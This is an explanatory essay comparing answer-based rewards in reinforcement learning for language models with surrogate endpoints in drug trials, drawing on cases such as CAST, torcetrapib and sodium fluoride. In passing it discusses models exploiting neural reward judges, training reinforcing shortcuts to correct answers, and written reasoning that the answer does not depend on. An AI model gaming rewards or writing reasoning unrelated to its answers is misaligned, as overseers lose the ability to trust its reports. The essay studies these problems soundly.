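# When a correct final answer is a valid surrogate for sound reasoning

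## Outcome rewards, sound reasoning and surrogate endpoints

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A program marks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text that led to correct answers. The mark is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. Developers use outcome rewards partly because they want correct answers, and partly because they hope a model that keeps reaching them will also learn to reason soundly.

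That hope depends on substituting a quantity that is easy to measure for one that is harder to measure and may matter more. Medical researchers have long made similar substitutions in drug trials, often measuring blood pressure or cholesterol when the real concern is strokes, heart attacks and deaths. Statisticians have worked out when the substitution is safe, partly by studying cases in which it went wrong.

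### How training on answers works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield many different responses. The chain of thought is the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so once the model has written an intermediate result, later steps can build on it.

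*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a prominent case of training a model with rewards for correct final answers. The researchers started with a model that had learned only to continue text and gave it a template with separate marked spaces for its reasoning and its answer. For mathematics, the model had to put its result in a box, where a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, was for following the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. This was deliberate, because the researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges for high scores. During training, the model's average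 accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out its arithmetic. Take eight attempts, of which three are correct. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. Each attempt then gets a score, its "advantage", which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

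- correct attempts: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- incorrect attempts: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The training step adjusts the model's weights to make the three correct attempts more likely and the five incorrect ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. A separate penalty limits how far the model can move from a reference version. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training also makes good steps in failed attempts less likely and blunders in successful attempts more likely.

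If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group because there is no contrast between attempts. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates on 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong.

They also proved that the update for a mixed group is the standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct attempts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. It follows, roughly, that a habit of reasoning is directly reinforced only if it appears more often in correct attempts than in incorrect attempts at the same problem. A habit equally common in both cancels out, however good or bad it is. The reward carries no other information about the reasoning. Formally, an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last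 (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the trade-off for a reward that scales well. When a solution of 200 tokens ends in a wrong answer, the reward does not show which step caused the failure.

### Three meanings of good reasoning

Researchers who ask whether a model reasons well may mean any of three things. The first is validity, which means that the written steps are correct and leave out nothing essential. The second is dependence, which means that the answer depends on those steps. The third is that the model uses the method the problem was meant to teach, and that this method works on new problems.

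A single multiplication is enough to show the difference between them. Suppose the problem in the GRPO example is 35 × 35, it is meant to teach multiplication in general, and the three correct attempts all end in 1225.

One of them reads "35 × 30 = 1040, 35 × 5 = 185, total 1225." The products should be 1050 and 175, but the two errors cancel. The method is the intended one and the answer comes from the written numbers, but the steps are invalid.

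In another attempt, the model correctly writes 35 × 30 = 1050, 35 × 5 = 175, and a total of 1225. But suppose it had already done the same multiplication internally before writing the first line. If an experimenter changed the written 175 to 185, the model would still answer 1225. The steps are valid and the method is general, but the answer does not depend on what the model wrote.

The remaining attempt multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12 and appends 25, which is a valid rule for squaring a two-digit number that ends in 5. The reasoning is valid and the answer depends on it, but this is the wrong method to have learned because it doesn't help with 34 × 37.

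All three attempts score +1.29.

Researchers use all of these meanings and don't always say which one they mean. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a chain of thought correct if it is "logically accurate and complete", which is validity. Pan and colleagues focus more on method. They want rewards that discourage shortcuts and memorised solutions, and they count the ability to generalise logical structures as part of true reasoning.

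In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) mainly examine whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. Their test cuts the chain short at successive points, forces the model to answer early, and compares the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain. If the cuts make little difference, the answer depends little on the chain. They also test whether an outsider can follow the reasoning. A second model receives the steps, with the answer deleted, and tries to name the answer, once with the question and once without. If its two answers agree, the steps count as sufficient. Yu and colleagues point out that a chain can pass this second test with necessary steps missing, so it is a looser standard than validity. They also note that a model may write checkable steps that play no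 part in its answer, or rely heavily on steps too vague for anyone to check.

The property that matters depends on the use. A student who reads a worked solution needs the steps to be valid. An overseer who reads a chain of thought to learn why a model acted as it did needs the answer to have depended on those steps, since valid steps that played no part in the answer would mislead. A developer who plans to use a model on unfamiliar problems cares most about the method. Here, "sound reasoning" means only that the steps are valid and complete, so the attempt with the cancelling errors is unsound and the other two correct attempts are sound, whatever their other faults.

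### Surrogate and true endpoints

An endpoint is what a clinical trial measures to judge a treatment. The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. The surrogate is expected to predict the treatment's benefit. Blood pressure is a familiar example. Patients do not feel their blood pressure from day to day, and few would care about the number for its own sake, but they do care about avoiding a stroke. Measuring a drug's effect on strokes takes many patients and many years, while its effect on blood pressure shows up quickly. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) introduces blood pressure as a leading example of a surrogate that researchers regard as valid.

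Three letters carry the comparison with training.

| Symbol | In a drug trial | In training on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the treatment | a blood-pressure drug | a training run, or a change of reward |
| S, the surrogate endpoint | blood pressure | a correct final answer |
| T, the true endpoint | strokes avoided | sound reasoning |

Three more quantities, which come from Wen and colleagues, describe how S and T are related in a model's responses. The share of responses with sound reasoning is p. The chance of a correct answer is α when the reasoning is sound and β when it is unsound. Accuracy, the overall share of correct answers, is then

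accuracy = pα + (1 − p)β.

The eight attempts at 35 × 35 illustrate the formula. Suppose one of the five incorrect attempts got every step right and then miscopied the total as 1252, while the other four made mistakes in the working. Three of the eight attempts are then sound, so p is 3/8. Two of those three have the correct answer, so α is 2/3. Of the five unsound attempts, only the one with the cancelling errors has the correct answer, so β is 1/5. The formula gives 2/8 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is the accuracy of the group. Eight attempts are far too few to estimate these values for a real model, but the formula holds for any number of attempts.

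A false-positive answer is a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning, and one of the three correct answers here is a false positive. Even a perfect checker would accept such an answer. In a checker error, by contrast, the marking program grades the answer incorrectly. Bista gives the typical case, a correct solution in a format that the program fails to recognise.

The value of β depends heavily on the problem. Blind guessing gives a β of 1/4 on a multiple-choice question with four options, but it almost never produces a correct four-digit product. A model that has memorised the product can still give it after nonsensical reasoning. Training can change β as well as p, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which changed.

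### The order of cause and effect

The analogy with medicine breaks down at one important point, the surrogate's place in the causal chain. A blood-pressure drug lowers blood pressure, which in turn prevents strokes, so the surrogate sits between the treatment and the outcome. *Causality, mediation and time* similarly describes cholesterol as a mediator through which the whole effect of medication on heart attacks and deaths would ideally pass. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) also write that a surrogate should ideally lie on the causal path from treatment to final endpoint, which is the idea behind the statistician Ross Prentice's well-known criteria for surrogates. They contrast this ideal with two weaker cases. The treatment may also affect survival by a separate route, such as a toxic side effect. Or it may affect the surrogate and survival independently,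 so that none of its effect on survival passes through the surrogate.

In a language model's response, the reasoning comes before the answer, so the causal order is Z, then T, then S. A correct answer is an effect of the reasoning rather than a mediator, because it cannot make the earlier steps valid. It is only partly an effect of the reasoning, since memorised results, lucky errors and computation that never appears in the text can also produce a correct answer.

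The danger with a drug is that it affects the true endpoint by a route that bypasses the surrogate. It may lower blood pressure as promised and still kill the patient through a side effect. Training on answers can instead improve the surrogate, accuracy, without improving the reasoning it stands for. It may strengthen the model's memory or its shortcuts, so that accuracy rises while the written reasoning stays the same or gets worse.

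Medicine has markers that are not on the causal path, and its experience with them as surrogates is discouraging. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming listed this problem first among the reasons why surrogates fail, in a talk summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). If a marker is not on the path by which the disease harms the patient, he said, a drug's effect on the marker does not reliably predict its effect on the patient. One of his examples was prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood that helps doctors detect prostate cancer and judge its likely course. Correlation with the disease is enough for those purposes, but Fleming argued that it is not enough for a surrogate endpoint.

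A final answer, like PSA, is a sign of the thing that matters rather than a cause of it, but that should not decide whether it is a good surrogate. If no unsound response ever reached a correct answer, so that β was zero and stayed there, accuracy would equal pα, and it could rise only if sound reasoning became more common or led to the correct answer more often. How good a surrogate the answer is depends on how rarely unsound reasoning can reach it.

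Training also has a feedback loop that a drug trial lacks. In a trial, a blood-pressure reading does not change the drug being tested. In RLVR, the final answer does not influence the reasoning within the same response, but the rewards for earlier answers shape the reasoning in later ones. The surrogate therefore both measures the treatment and changes it, so training will reinforce any shortcut to a correct answer that the model finds.

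### When the answer is the true endpoint

When a user wants only the final answer, a correct answer is T itself, not a surrogate for it. For example, a user who asks for the prime factors of 1591 and receives 37 and 43 can check them by multiplying. If the user wants only the factors, it makes no difference whether the reasoning before them was valid, decorative or absent. Contests that grade only the final result are similar. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that rewarding final answers was enough for leading models to master contests such as AIME, although they consider it an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. Proofs are the opposite case, because the reasoning is the desired result and there is often no separate answer to grade. They therefore trained their model on a reward for the proof itself.

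The surrogate question arises between these extremes, where a program can check the final answer but someone will also rely on the reasoning. The question remains even when the training problems have an answer key, because people will later use the model on problems without one, and a reader who cannot check the answer has to judge it by the steps.

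## Drugs whose surrogate endpoints misled, and some that did not

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and another biostatistician, David DeMets, drew a set of simple diagrams to explain why a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still fail the patient. Fleming went through them again in the talk that the Institute of Medicine summarised. Each diagram shows the routes by which a disease leads to harm, the routes by which a drug acts, and the place of the surrogate among them. A surrogate can mislead in four ways:

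- It lies off the disease pathway, as PSA does, and goes with the outcome only because something else causes both.
- The disease does harm by several pathways, and the drug acts only on the one that passes through the surrogate. The surrogate then makes the drug look better than it is.
- The drug helps by a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate misses a real benefit.
- The drug has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease process, and the surrogate does not register them.

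The CD4 count of a pregnant woman with HIV is another marker that predicts an outcome without being on the pathway that causes it. She is more likely to infect her baby if she has few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, point out that the amount of virus in her blood drives both her CD4 count and the risk to her baby. Interleukin-2, which stimulates immune cells, could raise her CD4 count late in pregnancy, but the baby would be in as much danger as before because the virus would remain.

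In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, two leading antibody measures favored the less effective vaccine. Compared with a control injection that gave no protection against the disease, the Aventis Pasteur vaccine cut cases by 85% and the SmithKline Beecham vaccine by 58%, yet the SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced the stronger response on both antibody measures. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is that the Aventis Pasteur vaccine had extra components, which provoked immune responses that those measures did not cover.

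### Drugs with harmful effects of their own

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats. Fleming and Powers write that more than 250,000 Americans a year took two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden deaths.

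Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a first stage in which every patient openly took a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients in whom it did were then randomly assigned to drug or placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone whose survival the trial compared.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped both drugs because too many patients taking them were dying. The final results covered 1,498 patients, with an average follow-up of 10 months.

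| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The totals, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also gives, amount to 8.3% and 3.5% of patients, so the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4. Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, a figure that is common in later accounts but somewhat too high for the final count.

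Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and nonlethal bouts of rapid heartbeat were no more common with the drugs than with placebo, so these less serious side effects did not reveal the danger. A smaller trial that tracked the extra beats and watched for such problems would probably have favoured the drugs.

Fleming attributes the deaths to effects of the drugs that the count of extra beats could not capture. The pattern of deaths fits this explanation. The drugs suppressed minor disturbances of rhythm but seem to have made fatal ones more likely, and 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo. But the investigators said the mechanism remained unknown, and because the trial measured only the net effect, it could not show whether suppressing the extra beats had some benefit that the harm outweighed.

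Like the first two drugs, moricizine suppressed the extra beats but did not save lives, which makes it doubtful that suppression did much good. In the first 14 days of a follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. Among patients who continued into the long-term phase, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia.

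A surrogate can mislead even when it correlates strongly with the outcome within the trial itself, as happened in a trial of Epogen for kidney disease. Patients with end-stage kidney disease are short of red blood cells. Epogen stimulates the body to make more, which raises haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. The Normal Hematocrit Trial compared a standard dose with a high dose in 1,233 patients. Across the two groups, each 10-point rise in haematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, which by Fleming's reckoning should have cut deaths by at least a quarter. Instead, the rate of death or heart attack was 30% higher with the high dose, with 38 more patients affected.

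Both findings can be true. Patients who reach a high haematocrit on a given dose may just have been healthier to begin with. Fleming and Powers raise the same possibility about cancer patients whose tumours shrink. These patients live longer, but perhaps only because stronger patients are more likely both to respond to treatment and to survive. Raising haematocrit with a drug does not make a sicker patient healthier, and the high dose also made blood clots more likely. This is an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse.

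### Cholesterol, statins and torcetrapib

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol builds up in artery walls and leads to heart attacks, so it lies on the disease pathway, but it took time to become a useful surrogate. Fleming described a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diet, hormones and older drugs. These treatments lowered LDL cholesterol by about 10% and reduced deaths from coronary heart disease, but deaths from other causes rose and overall survival did not improve. Statins were more potent, lowering LDL cholesterol by about 30%, and researchers only then began to see that a reduction of this size predicted longer survival.

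LDL cholesterol worked as a surrogate for statins because they lowered it a lot and did too little harm in other ways to cancel the benefit. The benefit need not all have come from lowering LDL cholesterol. Fleming gave the example of a treatment that lowers LDL cholesterol but also improves other blood fats. A second treatment that lowered LDL cholesterol by the same amount but had no effect on the other fats would look just as good by the surrogate and help patients less.

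Torcetrapib blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. This raises high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After 12 months, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%. Doctors wanted both changes, and judging by the record of statins, the fall in LDL cholesterol alone should have helped.

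According to NEJM Clinician, the manufacturer had planned an average follow-up of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days. Patients on torcetrapib had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the other group (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and died at 1.58 times the rate (1.14 to 2.19).

Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, and Fleming and Powers suggest that this may explain the deaths. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than patients whose pressure rose less. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because patients weren't randomly assigned to larger or smaller rises and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

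Another possibility is aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Torcetrapib raised it, and the risk of death was higher among torcetrapib patients whose potassium fell by more than the median amount. The investigators looked for this association only after the trial ended, so it is only suggestive evidence. They also could not rule out that blocking CETP is itself harmful.

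If the harm came from aldosterone or blood pressure, torcetrapib belongs with encainide and flecainide, as a drug that did harm through effects its surrogate did not measure. But earlier imaging trials suggest that the change in cholesterol also did little good. In an editorial published alongside the trial, Rader noted that those imaging trials had found no effect of torcetrapib on the progression of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. If raising HDL cholesterol in this way had protected the arteries, the build-up should have slowed at least somewhat.

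Fleming and Powers take torcetrapib as a warning against bridging, their term for using a surrogate's record with one class of drugs to justify it for another class that works differently. Fleming agreed that a surrogate would be supported if many classes of drugs with different mechanisms showed the same relation between surrogate and outcome, but he added that cholesterol seemed to have that kind of support until torcetrapib. It is hard to know in advance how much variety in mechanism is enough.

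### More bone, weaker bone

Women with low bone density break bones more often, and sodium fluoride makes bone denser. In a four-year trial, researchers gave 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo, along with calcium in both groups.

Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and by 10% to 12% at the top of the thigh bone, relative to placebo. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Fractures elsewhere in the skeleton were three times as common with fluoride, at 72 compared with 24.

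Lindsay (1990), in the editorial *Fluoride and Bone*, explained how fluoride could add bone without making it stronger. Fluoride becomes part of the mineral crystals in bone and changes their size and structure, which may weaken them. The new bone can also be disorganised, more like the immature bone that the body lays down quickly than like normal adult bone. A density scan measures the amount of mineral but not how well the bone is formed. Lindsay accepted that bone density helps doctors predict who will have a fracture. Density is a reasonable guide to strength in women who are not taking fluoride, but fluoride changed the relation between density and strength.

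The result also depended on where the researchers measured density. Fluoride added bone mainly to the spine, which is largely spongy bone. Density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard, compact bone. A scan of the spine alone would have shown a large improvement and missed this loss. Two of Fleming and DeMets's patterns therefore apply, because the drug also affected the structure of bone, and density covered only part of what determines whether a bone breaks.

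The evidence has weak points. Only 135 of the 202 women completed the trial. Lindsay noted that most fractures outside the spine were incomplete, although complete ones were still twice as common with fluoride. One correspondent in Kanis, Mallette and colleagues' *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* objected that the trial's design may have made the risks look larger and the benefits smaller than they were. Lindsay also mentioned a French trial of a lower dose in which one analysis favoured fluoride.

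Later evidence, however, supports the main result. Kleerekoper and his team in Detroit ran a parallel trial in 84 women, and Lindsay described its results as similar. A decade later, Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues reviewed the trials together in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (2000). They concluded that fluoride raises bone density in the lower spine without reducing spinal fractures, and that higher doses increase the risk of other fractures.

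### The size and timing of an effect

Even a surrogate on the right pathway may not show how large an effect has to be, or how long it has to last, before patients benefit. This is often a problem in trials of cancer drugs, which commonly measure progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies, because it gives results sooner than overall survival does.

Bevacizumab (Avastin) restricts the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, according to a Health News Review article quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman. The agency revoked that approval after several randomised trials showed significant side effects and no improvement in survival.

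The drug delayed tumour growth, as the surrogate indicated, but this did not lead to longer life. The delay may have been too short to matter, the cancer may have progressed faster afterwards, or the side effects may have cancelled a small gain. A finding of no improvement in survival is consistent with all three explanations. Fleming and Powers rank progression-free survival below a validated surrogate, and consider it reasonably likely to predict a benefit only in some solid tumours and only when the effect is large.

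Progression-free survival can also understate a drug's benefit. Checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, produce some of their benefit late. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020), DeMets, Psaty and Fleming discuss a pooled analysis in which the drugs' effects on progression-free survival had a correlation of only 0.42 with their effects on overall survival. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.81, so the true correlation could be close to zero or fairly strong. They think progression-free survival is insensitive to the drugs' longer-term effects.

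Whether a surrogate predicts the outcome can depend on when researchers measure it. Doctors treat heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs that reopen the blocked artery, so blood flow through the artery is a natural surrogate for survival. In a trial of two such drugs, 51% of patients on reteplase had full flow after 60 minutes, compared with 37% on alteplase, and reteplase was still ahead at 90 minutes. Yet in a later trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was slightly higher with reteplase, at 7.43% against 7.22%. Fleming and Powers found that at 30 minutes in the first trial, 39% of patients on alteplase had full flow, compared with 27% on reteplase. The 30-minute reading may have mattered more, since heart muscle dies while the artery is closed, but nobody knew beforehand which reading to trust.

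### A benefit that the surrogate missed

Chronic granulomatous disease is a rare inherited disorder in which the white blood cells that swallow microbes produce too little superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that helps kill the microbes. As a result, patients get repeated, severe infections.

Researchers had good reason to expect interferon gamma, a protein that activates immune cells, to help by correcting this defect. In a small earlier study, it had increased patients' superoxide production and their cells' ability to kill bacteria, and both measures reached the normal range in the two patients who responded best. Fleming recalled that the planners of the main trial first intended to use bacterial killing as the endpoint, partly because they did not want to give half of the children three placebo injections a week throughout a long trial. But they worried that it might mislead, so they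 decided to count serious infections for up to a year instead.

*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection in chronic granulomatous disease* (1991) reports on 128 patients with a median age of 15. Serious infections occurred in 14 of the 63 patients on interferon and 30 of the 65 on placebo. Including repeat infections, the interferon group had 20 and the placebo group had 56. Superoxide production did not change significantly, and Fleming and Powers add that there was no detectable effect on bacterial killing either. The trial would have missed the treatment's benefit if it had used the surrogate endpoint its planners first had in mind.

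Nobody is sure how interferon gamma protected these patients. Fleming speculated that it might kill bacteria at a level too low for the test to detect, or increase the uptake of antibiotics. The treatment worked whether or not patients were taking preventive antibiotics, so antibiotics are unlikely to explain the whole benefit. In Fleming and DeMets's scheme, the drug either helps through a mechanism that bypasses the surrogate or has an effect on the surrogate that is too small to measure.

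### HIV and the value of a close surrogate

Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, recount how pressure for faster answers early in the AIDS epidemic led researchers to judge drugs by CD4 counts instead of waiting for patients to fall ill or die. When combinations of powerful antiviral drugs arrived, researchers turned to viral load, the amount of virus in the blood.

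Viral load has the advantage of measuring the cause of the disease. The virus destroys the immune system, and antiviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so their main benefit has to come from lowering viral load. A CD4 count reflects damage already done. Fleming and Powers therefore class it as only a correlate, but consider a large and lasting fall in viral load reasonably likely to predict a benefit in some settings.

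They still do not call viral load a validated surrogate. Fleming thought it was probably quite reliable if a drug kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150, whose immune systems are badly damaged. He was much less sure about recently infected patients, in whom a reliable surrogate would save the most time. These patients may not become ill for many years, and a drug's other effects can matter more over that time.

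Fleming made a similar point about colon cancer, saying that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." The return of the disease after surgery predicts death well because it comes so close to death.

Whether a surrogate is valid also depends on the treatment and the outcome. Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well, and on heart failure poorly. They regard HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as a validated surrogate for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels. Yet in ACCORD, a trial of more aggressive treatment for type 2 diabetes, a further one-point reduction in HbA1c came with more deaths, possibly because very low blood sugar is dangerous.

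### How much case histories can prove

One well-run trial is enough to show that a surrogate can fail, however many other surrogates have succeeded. CAST refuted the assumption that suppressing extra heartbeats must be good for patients, and its patients were people in whom the drugs had suppressed them. The Normal Hematocrit Trial refuted the assumption that a strong correlation is enough to make a surrogate valid.

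Trials are much less informative about why a surrogate failed. Random assignment can show that a drug caused the extra deaths, but not how. The investigators could not identify the mechanism for encainide and flecainide, or for torcetrapib. The patterns that Fleming and DeMets describe are often after-the-fact explanations, and they are most useful as a list of things to check before relying on a surrogate.

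Case histories cannot show how often surrogates fail. Healthy Skepticism cites CAST and "many other examples" in advising doctors not to start a treatment on surrogate results alone. The examples support caution, but a list of failures does not include the total number of drugs judged by surrogates. According to FDA figures cited by Health News Review, 45% of the new drugs the agency approved between 2010 and 2012 relied on a surrogate. The few famous disasters could be a small fraction of such drugs, or many other failures could have gone unnoticed.

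The known surrogate failures are also a biased sample. A failure is discovered only if someone runs a trial that measures the real outcome, and a drug that kills patients attracts more attention than one that does nothing. Benefits that the surrogate misses are probably the hardest to find, because developers usually have little reason to pay for a larger trial when a drug fails to move the surrogate. Interferon gamma is a known exception because its investigators changed the endpoint before the trial began.

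## The formal criteria for a surrogate, applied to answer correctness

A researcher deciding whether to trust a new surrogate needs a definition to test it against. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the definition that most later work starts from. S is a surrogate for T if a test of "the treatment has no effect on S" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on T". If blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes in this sense, a drug changes the rate of strokes if and only if it changes blood pressure.

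The definition concerns only whether there is an effect, not its size. Prentice considered requiring a link between the sizes of the two effects but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply. He also tied the definition to the treatments under comparison, but allowed that evidence for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments. Similarly, evidence that correct answers are a good surrogate under one training method does not automatically carry over to another.

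### Prentice's criterion

To make the definition checkable, Prentice added the criterion that T must not depend on the treatment Z once S is known. For example, patients with the same blood pressure must have the same risk of a stroke whichever drug they took. Sodium fluoride failed this criterion, because bone of a given density was apparently weaker in women who took it.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, worked through the logic for an outcome that either happens or does not. When S also has two values, the overall rate of T in a treatment group is a weighted average:

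P(T=1 | Z) = P(T=1 | S=1, Z) × P(S=1 | Z) + P(T=1 | S=0, Z) × P(S=0 | Z)

Under the criterion, the risks P(T=1 | S=1, Z) and P(T=1 | S=0, Z) are the same in every treatment group. A treatment can then change the rate of T only by changing how many patients have S = 1, so a treatment with no effect on S has no effect on T. The reverse inference also requires S to predict T. If the two risks were equal, a treatment could move any number of patients from S = 0 to S = 1 without changing the rate of T.

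Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, applied the criterion to a trial of interferon alfa for macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug did harm, with 54% of patients on interferon losing at least three lines by one year, compared with 38% on placebo.

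| Patients who lost three lines within a year | Interferon | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who had lost two lines at six months | 38 of 47 (81%) | 30 of 38 (79%) |
| Of those who had not | 9 of 40 (23%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

For the criterion to hold, the two percentages in each row must be equal apart from chance. Buyse and Molenberghs treat it as satisfied, and the percentages in the first row are very close. But they also point out that the criterion requires researchers to establish that a difference is zero, while a statistical test can only fail to find one. The second row shows this difficulty, because with so few patients, 23% and 14% could reflect the same underlying risk or quite different ones.

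Surrogates with more than two values raise a further problem. Buyse and Molenberghs invented a data set in which patients with a low, middle or high value of S have a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of the outcome, whichever treatment they take. The treatment moves equal numbers of patients from the middle value to each extreme. This has a large effect on S but none on T, because the extra good and bad outcomes cancel. Prentice had foreseen such cases and added an assumption to exclude them. The problem can arise when answers can earn partial credit, but not when a program marks them only as right or wrong.

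*Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (Berger, 2004) makes the same point more generally. The criterion by itself guarantees that an effect on T will show up as an effect on S, but not that an effect on S implies one on T, which is the inference researchers usually want to make.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would meet his criteria. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. A person whose cholesterol has just fallen may still have damage from years of high cholesterol, so two people with the same reading today may face different risks. Decades later, the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports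 (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

### Why a good answer-based surrogate fails the criterion

In training, the two "treatment groups" are the model's responses before and after a training run. The criterion then requires that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning stay the same, and that the share of wrong answers with sound reasoning also stay the same.

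Suppose that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, so α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, and that training changes neither. What training does change is p, the share of responses with sound reasoning, which rises from 40% to 70%. Out of 100 responses at each stage:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, correct answer | 36 | 63 |
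| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 4 | 7 |
| Unsound reasoning, correct answer | 12 | 6 |
| Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | 48 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 48% | 69% |
| Sound share of correct answers | 75% | 91% |
| Sound share of wrong answers | 8% | 23% |

The criterion fails in both rows where it applies, because the sound share rises from 75% to 91% among correct answers and from 8% to 23% among wrong ones. It fails even though accuracy depends only on soundness. Accuracy equals 0.2 + 0.7p, so each 10-point rise in soundness raises accuracy by 7 points.

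A correct answer works like a positive diagnostic test for sound reasoning. A positive result is more trustworthy in a clinic where the disease is common than in the general population, where a larger share of positives are false, even though the test works equally well in both places. Sound reasoning is more common after training, so a correct answer is then more likely to reflect it.

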